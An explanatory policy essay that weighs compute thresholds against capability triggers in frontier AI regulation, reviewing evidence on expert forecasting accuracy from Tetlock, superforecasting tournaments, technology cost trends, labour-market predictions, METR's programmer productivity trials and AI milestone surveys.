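# Expert forecasting accuracy and the choice between fixed thresholds and capability triggers in AI regulation

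## The question and the argument behind it

Governments that want to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have to decide which models their rules cover and when the duties begin. One method is to measure how much computation a developer used to train the model. Another is to test what the model can do. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie stronger safeguards to capabilities, while regulators have used training computation as a stand-in for capability.

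*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, describes the laws on these "frontier" models that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. A US federal law is still in dispute. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that a draft bill with a fixed computation threshold would in time cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

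Some people think the record of expert forecasting settles the choice between fixed thresholds and capability triggers. They argue that experts predict technology and its economic effects badly, so rules should respond to capabilities as people observe them rather than rely on thresholds set years ahead. This argument has several steps, and a person can accept the claim about experts while rejecting the rest.

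### One model, two ways to cover it

Suppose a legislator is drafting a safety duty with a single hypothetical model in mind, which its developer plans to train with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and the total for a training run measures the computation used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that speed, the hypothetical run would keep 10,000 such chips busy for about 16 weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

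A legislator could require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, to test the model and secure it against theft. The developer would then know before training starts that the duty will apply. Alternatively, the duty could begin when testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon. In that case, nobody would know whether the rule covers a model until the model at least partly exists and somebody has tested it.

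If the model passes the weapons test, both drafts cover it. The drafts differ on other models. If a competitor with better training methods gets the same dangerous skill from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation threshold fails to cover its model, which is a miss. If another company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a model that is no help with weapons, the threshold covers it anyway, which is a false alarm. Tests produce both errors too. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Karnofsky, warns that a model may look harmless in testing and then show the ability once someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it tools. A model may also look dangerous because it has memorised answers to similar tasks.

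### What a rule can fix in advance

Both drafts are ex ante rules, meaning legal duties that apply before any harm has occurred. An ex post rule attaches a legal consequence, such as liability for damages, to harm that has already happened. Lawyers also use the two terms to distinguish laws whose content is set before people act from laws whose content is set afterwards, as Kaplow (1992) does in *Rules Versus Standards*. A duty to "take reasonable care before release" is ex ante with respect to harm, even if a court decides only years later what reasonable care required.

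A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. Computation serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk the rule is meant to address. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and describes them as a way to pre-select models for closer attention. A proxy can also stop serving its purpose, as *The governance misspecification problem* illustrates with historical rules before it turns to compute thresholds. A capability trigger instead imposes a duty when a model is found, usually by testing, to be able to do a specified thing.

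Drafters can settle three parts of any such rule in advance: the duty, the quantity to be measured, and the level of that quantity at which the duty starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly separates a threshold's metric (risk, capability or computation) from its function in regulation. The parts can vary independently. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that a threshold for requiring further scrutiny and a threshold for halting development should use different metrics.

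In Karnofsky's worked example, the drafters of a capability trigger specify a quantity, a level and a duty in advance. The quantity is the chance that a malicious person would succeed in producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon with the model's advice. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The level is a "substantial" chance, for instance more than 10 percent. The duty is to deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot do this must not deploy or even store the model.

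A capability trigger, like a fixed threshold, is therefore set in advance, but its drafters leave open when it will activate. Nobody knows when a developer will first cross a given compute threshold either, but each developer can tell from its own training plan whether its next model will. With a capability trigger, the developer has to wait for the test results.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for triggers runs as follows.

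1. Experts forecast AI capabilities and their economic effects poorly.
2. A threshold fixed in advance works only if such forecasts are right.
3. A capability trigger does not need such forecasts.
4. Capability triggers are therefore better than thresholds fixed in advance.

The steps usually appear separately, in work by people with different aims. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduced a debate on expert political judgment, gives a popular version of premise 1: many experts have difficulty beating a random guess, or a "dart-throwing chimp". Depp's *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* applies this idea to AI and goes further, arguing that uncertainty about a technology's future is a permanent feature of innovation that better data will not remove.

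Some recent history supports premise 2, that fixed thresholds depend on forecasts. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht recalls that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly targeted the technical approach of the day and found that developers had moved on. He thinks the compute thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have made it hard to classify the models that came a year later.

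Still, whether a threshold works depends on what it is used for. Heim and Koessler recommend computation only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would be subject to notification and testing, and the test results would help determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the threshold were in the wrong place, some companies would run unnecessary tests and regulators would miss some models they should have examined. The same mistake would have far more serious consequences if the threshold decided who may release a model at all. A compute threshold also rests on a guess about how much danger comes with a given amount of computation, not on a forecast of growth or employment, so the record of economic forecasting is only indirectly relevant to it.

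The best support for premise 3 is Karnofsky's observation that people can adopt a trigger without agreeing on whether the danger is close. People who expect the weapons capability soon will expect the duty to apply soon, while people who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than some testing. This is an advantage over a rule whose timing everyone must agree on first.

But it removes the need for only one kind of forecast. The drafters must still guess which capabilities will matter, and the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that today's triggers may later look ill-conceived or irrelevant. They must also guess the lead time, which is how long a rule's safeguards take to start working once the rule is activated. If good security takes two years to build and the tests give six months' warning, the trigger fires too late. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty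 begins when tests suggest that the capability is near. That judgment is also a forecast, though over a shorter period than the forecasts criticized in premise 1.

Even if all three premises are true, step 4 does not follow from them alone. A rule that does not rely on long-range forecasts can still be the worse choice if testing is unreliable or a late response would be very harmful.

### Two other conclusions from the same premise

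A reader of premise 1 may conclude that legislatures should do much less, which is the view Dickinson (2026) takes in *Law Proofing the Future*. He borrows the knowledge problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can possess the knowledge needed to direct an economy, because that knowledge is dispersed and partly tacit. Dickinson notes that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, despite at least a century of interest and a great deal of data, so he sees little hope of writing wise statutes about generative AI now. He thinks a statute turns a temporary guess into binding law that is hard to repeal.

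Dickinson would rely on courts and on general law, such as negligence, fraud and consumer protection, which judges extend to new facts case by case. Courts can do this even when software is opaque. In litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let the claims go forward although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. By Dickinson's reasoning, a capability trigger is hardly better than a compute threshold, since it is also a technology-specific rule based on a guess about what will prove dangerous.

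People can hold this position and still expect AI to become very powerful. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer interviewed by Robert Wiblin, thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. He opposes early regulation because the wrong rules could lock society into a brittle order.

The difficulty for the court-centred view is that knowledge is only one of the things that matter. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names three others: whether the party that caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A year earlier Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the main points into a short piece of mathematics. A firm spends *x* on care, and the probability *p(x)* of an accident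 falls as it spends more. If the accident would do harm *h*, society wants the level of care that minimises

*x + p(x) · h*.

A firm with assets *y*, facing a probability *q* that anyone will sue it, minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

In an invented example, the firm has $50 billion, the harm would be $1 trillion, and the chance of a suit is one half. The firm then takes as much care as if the harm were $25 billion, a fortieth of the true figure.

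Regulation has its own defect in the model, the one Dickinson worries about. The regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard suited to the average firm. Low-risk firms then take too much care and high-risk firms too little. Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Liability alone is best if firms can always pay and victims always sue, and it adds nothing to regulation if the incentives it creates are weak enough. Applied to AI, this leaves Dickinson's case fairly strong for defamation or deceptive sales practices, where defendants can cover the losses, but it looks much weaker for the weapons scenario.

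The other rival conclusion is the opposite, that governments should act earlier, because a dangerous capability may arrive before anyone is ready if experts cannot say when it will come. Kolt (2024) writes that AI capabilities can emerge without warning and that harms can follow just as suddenly. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, objects to capability triggers on the ground that by the time testers demonstrate a capability, a dangerous change may already have happened in some ability that nobody measured.

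Abaluck's remedy is more forecasting. AI models with read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes would estimate the probability of specified disasters, and a high enough probability would set off regulatory oversight. His proposal directly challenges the idea that poor forecasts should push regulators towards observation.

To act early, governments must decide what to act on. *Radical Optionality* points out that precaution gives little guidance here, because it starts from uncertainty about the very risks it addresses. The paper suggests that governments instead prepare to regulate, so that they can respond to a wide range of outcomes. The fact that experts are often wrong also doesn't show that governments should act sooner, because capabilities may arrive later than experts expect. That conclusion requires showing either that capabilities usually arrive sooner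 than experts predict, or that a late rule does much more damage than an early one.

### What it means to forecast poorly

Many forecasts are too vague to score. At a conference in June 2026, reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noted that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. A forecast that others can score needs a number, a date and a clearly defined event. Abaluck's example is the question of whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 a year earlier without certain safeguards. Access to that model must be a substantial cause of the incident.

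The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities forecast and what happened. An event that happened counts as 1, an event that did not counts as 0, and lower scores are better:

*Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (forecast − outcome)²*

The table works it through for three invented events. Each cell gives the probability and then the squared gap.

| Event within the year | Outcome | Expert | "No change" | Trend extrapolation |
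|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set laboratory-troubleshooting test | Yes (1) | 0.9 → 0.01 | 0 → 1.00 | 0.8 → 0.04 |
| A training run exceeds a set size | No (0) | 0.7 → 0.49 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.16 |
| Half of all firms use AI in production | No (0) | 0.2 → 0.04 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **0.33** | **0.07** |

The expert scored better than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting 50 percent every time, and better than the "no change" rule, which assumes that nothing new will happen. But the expert did worse than trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. Nearly all of the expert's penalty comes from one confident mistake, which is a reason to distrust scores based on a handful of questions.

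The right baseline depends on what is being forecast. "No change" is hard to beat for quantities that barely move, but for AI it is often very easy to beat. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation has grown about four times a year since 2010, or 64 times over three years. An expert who forecast a 30-fold rise over three years would have been far more accurate than "no change" but much less accurate than an extrapolation of the trend. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, for instance from the resources the human brain uses. Forecasts from first principles need to be shown to be more accurate than extrapolation.

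A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many events. A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. If 30 of 100 milestones arrive on time and a forecaster gave each of the 100 a 30 percent chance, the calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.21, but the forecasts don't help a legislator tell which 30 to prepare for. Tetlock therefore also asks for resolution, which means that forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not.

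For forecasts of dates, the distinction between bias and random error matters most to a legislator. Suppose four milestones each arrive five years sooner than experts predicted. The mean squared error is 25, and all of it comes from bias. If two instead arrive five years early and two arrive five years late, the mean squared error is still 25, but the average error is zero. A legislator who knows about the bias can subtract five years from the forecasts and set a fixed threshold accordingly. Random error cannot be corrected this way, so it gives a rule that leaves the date open its clearest advantage. Evidence that experts consistently predict milestones too late would support acting sooner, so a finding that experts forecast badly can support different policies depending on the type of error.

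None of these measures applies to the forecasts regulators care about most, because nobody can build a scoring record on catastrophes that have not happened. Abaluck would test his forecasting models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. A good record on those would be some evidence of skill, but a forecaster who can predict when the next model will be released may still be unable to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that kills a million people.

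## How well experts have forecast technology and economic effects

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that experts forecast poorly, comes from forecasts about politics, economics and older technologies, not AI. The outcomes of thousands of these forecasts are now known.

### Tetlock's experts

The usual citation is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017), first published in 2005. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) reports that Tetlock asked 284 people, including officials, professors and journalists, about events from 1984 to 2003. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that they typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience in their field.

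On a typical question, the expert divided ten points among three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, from 1.75 to 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Some accounts give a total of about 28,000 predictions, while a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. The figures are probably consistent, since each three-way question produces three probabilities.

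Tetlock found that experts barely beat a "chimp" strategy that gives every answer a one-in-three chance. Trend extrapolation did slightly better than the average expert, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

The experts Tetlock studied were also overconfident. He said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they gave a 90 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of those they considered certain did not. A legislator could correct for some of this by reading an expert's 90 percent as 70 percent, which would improve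 the forecasts' calibration but not their resolution.

The experts who did worst, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs, tended to explain everything through one big idea. The others, whom he calls foxes, drew on many sources and changed their minds more readily. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound that the hedgehogs did much worse than even random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat extrapolation too.

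I would be a mistake to read all this as a verdict on expert advice about AI.

The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock's questions were hard and that the fixed answers helped random guessing by ruling out absurd predictions, such as GDP growing by a million percent. Experts might have beaten chance by more on easier questions. They also answered alone, probably often off the top of their heads, with little at stake. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, and a regulator can always take an average. The questions also concerned elections, wars and economic growth, so they bear more on whether experts can foresee what AI will do to society than on whether they can foresee what a model will be able to do.

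Tetlock found that undergraduates forecast less accurately than experts, which suggests that lawmakers would do even worse than experts if they ignored them and guessed for themselves.

Imagining detailed scenarios can also lead experts to overestimate probabilities. Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into many combinations of election results, referendums and downturns. The probabilities for the combinations should have added up to 1, but they averaged 1.58 in total, and 2.09 among the foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once someone had spelled it out.

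Gardner and Tetlock recommend decentralised decisions and small experiments, which seems to support rules that respond to observation, but they also recommend preparing for shocks whose timing nobody can predict. An earthquake in Christchurch killed 181 people in 2011, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti had killed hundreds of thousands the year before. They attribute the difference to New Zealand's sturdier infrastructure. A building code sets a fixed standard in advance and works without a forecast of when an earthquake will happen. It does need a rough probability, which is easier to estimate for earthquakes than for most political or economic events.

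### Forecasters who did better

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

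The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. Both teamwork and training made forecasts more accurate. After the first year the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2 percent, in five teams of 12. These original superforecasters stayed well ahead of everyone else in the second year. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

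Mellers and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, so forecasting 50 percent on every yes-or-no question earns 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would earn on a 0-to-1 scale. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week after a question opened, hardly better than forecasting 50 percent every time, and 0.26 in the last week before it closed. Superforecasters went from 0.25 to 0.07, so they were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, which means superforecasters had a lead of perhaps a few months.

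AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, which is a short time for a law, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 percent. The evidence is less encouraging at five years, when most experts do only marginally better than random guessing, according to an article Tetlock co-wrote that is quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*.

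The tournament's results therefore support capability triggers more than they support thresholds meant to last a decade. Karnofsky's buffer depends on judging whether a dangerous capability is near, and the tournament's selected, trained forecasters were good at predicting events a few months ahead, although those events were geopolitical.

### Technologies predicted decades ahead

Retrospective scores for technology forecasts vary widely, partly because scorers define success differently. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews the few earlier studies. Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38 or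 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of those 11 or more years ahead. Stricter scoring cannot explain the drop, because the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window.

Albright (2002) applied an easier test to forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000, checking only whether they had come true by then. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication had come true, but the figure was below about 50 percent in every other field. A smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) scored 18 predictions about mental health care after 30 years and judged 13 of them correct. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

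Kott and Perconti studied 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and Kott and Perconti describe overall accuracy as "quite high". They also found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies with physical effects, a division that also matters in Albright's results.

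Their scoring was generous in some ways. They counted a technology as achieved if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, and they left out predictions too vague to judge. They also rewrote hedged forecasts as flat statements, so the scores are of little use for judging calibration. But they published in 2018, which gave the technologies less time to appear than the forecasters had allowed.

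A more serious limitation for regulation is that such a list contains only things somebody predicted, so a technology that arrived without warning does not lower the score. Such surprises matter a lot to regulators, because a rule written around the predicted dangers would miss them. Still, the results from Albright and from Kott and Perconti suggest that experts can often name the information technologies that will exist in 20 or 30 years, though Fye and colleagues found that they rarely get the date right.

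### Cost trends

The falling cost of existing products may be the most predictable part of technological change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well costs could be forecast for 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and compared them with what happened.

Their method is a form of trend extrapolation. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as moving each year by an average amount *μ* plus a random shock:

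*y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + shock*.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, they add *τ* times the average past change to today's value. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster has estimated the average from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

*K² · (τ + τ²/m)*.

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from a mistaken estimate of the trend, which causes larger errors the further ahead the forecast extends.

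Suppose a cost falls about 10 percent a year (*μ* = −0.1), with *K* = 0.1 and 20 years of past changes. After five years, the central forecast is 61 percent of today's cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of 47 to 78 percent. After 20 years, the central forecast is 14 percent, with a range of 7 to 25 percent. The forecaster can be fairly sure that the cost will be much lower in 20 years, despite knowing very little about its exact level.

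Cost trends differ widely between technologies. In 2013 dollars, the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. They suspect that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias experts, but recommend using expert opinion alongside extrapolation.

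According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several extrapolation rules and found that Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, under which costs fall at a steady rate over time, was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Using both therefore offers less protection against error than using two independent rules would.

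These backtests cover only the unit costs of technologies with a run of past cost data. People can extrapolate training computation in much the same way, but not how much danger comes with a given amount of computation, since nobody has decades of data on that.

### Jobs at risk and radiologists

Forecasting economic effects requires predicting both what a technology can do and what employers and workers will do with it. Two well-known claims about AI and jobs show how easily people overlook the second part.

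In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability of at least 70 percent that computers could do the job over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

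US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to roughly 158 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Frey and Osborne's claim was about whether jobs could technically be automated, so this growth doesn't contradict it, though it does contradict people who read the paper as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. Because the estimate has no firm date or observable outcome, it is very hard to score and is weak evidence either way on expert accuracy.

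At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. This statement combines a forecast about capability with a conclusion about the demand for labour. The capability forecast is hard to score because Hinton did not say which tasks he meant or how to measure performance on them.

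Hinton's conclusion about labour was wrong over the period he named. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 positions that year. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* the same year that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, so even an accurate forecast of what image software could do would not have been enough to forecast hiring.

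### The effect of AI tools on programmers

A better test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The researchers also asked experts to forecast the result.

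| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, before starting | −24% |
| The programmers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the economists expected programmers to need about 61 minutes with it, but the programmers needed about 119. The experts knew the study's design and could earn money for accuracy. They were also estimating the effect of existing tools, which should be easier than forecasting. Even the programmers misjudged the effect after weeks of using the tools, although their time estimates for individual tasks were fairly informative.

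Becker and colleagues warn against generalising. The programmers knew their large, mature codebases very well, which left less for AI to add, and the researchers think people working on new or unfamiliar code might have sped up substantially. The 95 percent confidence interval was a 2 to 39 percent increase in time, so the true effect could have been small, but it was very unlikely to be near the forecasts.

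The measured effect soon changed. METR (2026) reported in February that in a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new participants, the estimate was 4 percent less. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for that reason.

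The experiment became less reliable as the tools became more useful, which is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate only after effects have been observed. Surveys are an imperfect substitute. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. Both results could be right, because the respondents did different work from the programmers in the trial, but METR suspects that people overstate their gains.

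More recent measurements point to larger effects. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI, so this measures the gap between two models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

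In 2025, the machine-learning experts predicted a 38 percent cut in time, which corresponds to working about 1.6 times as fast. They may have been right about where the tools were heading but a year or two early. That would fit Tetlock's remark to Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. This remains a guess, though, because nobody has repeated the original trial without the selection problem.

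### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Nobody can yet score the most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's effects on the US economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 superforecasters among the respondents, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

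The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts by governments and companies. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happens, they expect growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent, with AI responsible for around half of the fall, about 10 million jobs. They are very unsure of these forecasts, and their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

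Karger and colleagues also found that when experts disagreed about the long run, they disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would improve. If so, a regulator who could measure capabilities perfectly would still not know how many jobs were at risk. Capability triggers are much better suited to harms that follow closely from a capability, such as help with a weapon, than to unemployment.

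Other projections differ even more. The paper cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The measures differ, but the gap is too large for both views to be close to right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years.

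Early data on how AI affects employment is inconclusive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but found no clear link between the decline and whether a worker's firm had adopted AI.

Outcomes in 2030 will give a first indication of whose forecasts were right. Researchers can score the forecasts for the rapid scenario only if something close to that scenario happens, and the economists think it probably won't. Researchers may therefore never be able to test the predictions that matter most for policy on extreme outcomes.

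### What regulators expect their rules to cost

Regulators also forecast the economic effects of their own rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates made before 28 rules took effect with later assessments. Regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 of the rules and underestimated them for only three.

For rules from the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected, rather than because each unit cost less to remove. If an agency expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each and only 60 comply, it has overestimated the total cost by $40 million and probably overestimated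 the benefits too.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Regulators consistently overestimated their unit costs, and the authors think unexpected innovation was an important reason. When firms could choose how to comply, they found cheaper methods than the regulators had known about. Most of these rules covered the environment or safety in established industries, so the results are only suggestive for a new duty to test AI models. They are still a reason to ask whether low compliance costs reflect cheaper methods or poor compliance.

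### Which forecasts failed

The table compares the main results. An error has no direction where forecasters missed both ways or the scorers did not report one.

| What people forecast | Horizon | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic events (Tetlock) | Often several years | Barely better than equal odds | Too confident |
| Geopolitical events, by superforecasters (Mellers and colleagues) | Mostly under a year | Much better than other forecasters | None reported |
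| Dates of new technologies (Fye and colleagues) | 11 years or more | 14% successful | None reported |
| Computing and communication technologies (Albright) | 33 years | About 80% correct | None reported |
| Unit costs of existing technologies (Farmer and Lafond) | Years to decades | Predictable within widening ranges | Both |
| Demand for radiologists (Hinton) | 5 to 10 years | Wrong | Change expected too soon |
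| Time AI saves programmers (Becker and colleagues) | Existing tools | Wrong sign | Too optimistic about AI |
| Total cost of regulations (Harrington and colleagues) | After the rule takes effect | Half of 28 estimates too high | Too high |

Outside AI capabilities, premise 1 holds for forecasts of dates and specific events several years away, and of how quickly a new technology will change work. It is wrong, or at least much too strong, for forecasts of cost trends, and of events less than a year away when skilled forecasters work together.

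There is some evidence that experts expect economic effects too soon, but it is limited. People remember Hinton's remark because it failed, and the METR trial involved 16 programmers. Some AI forecasts have erred in the other direction. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often underestimated progress on benchmarks, and forecasts of AI companies' revenue have also been too low. Hinton being early about radiologists is therefore a poor reason to delay every AI rule, since experts may underestimate progress in capabilities even if they expect labour-market effects too soon.

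## How well experts have forecast AI capabilities

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score than forecasts of jobs or growth because they can name a test and a date. In the earliest large set of such forecasts, from 2016, predictions that were too early roughly balanced those that were too late. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have expected AI to reach test scores later than it did, though they have sometimes overestimated what it could do outside the tests.

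### Milestones forecast in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing good Python code and winning at the computer game StarCraft. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He subtracted one year to allow for the lab's work, so he compared the results with the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

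He judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the milestones, and the researchers' probabilities added up to about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50 percent every time.

The researchers predicted the total number of successes more accurately than the outcomes of individual tasks. Their forecasts scored about 0.21, and giving every task a 31 percent chance, the actual success rate, would have scored about the same. But their ranking of the tasks had some value, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

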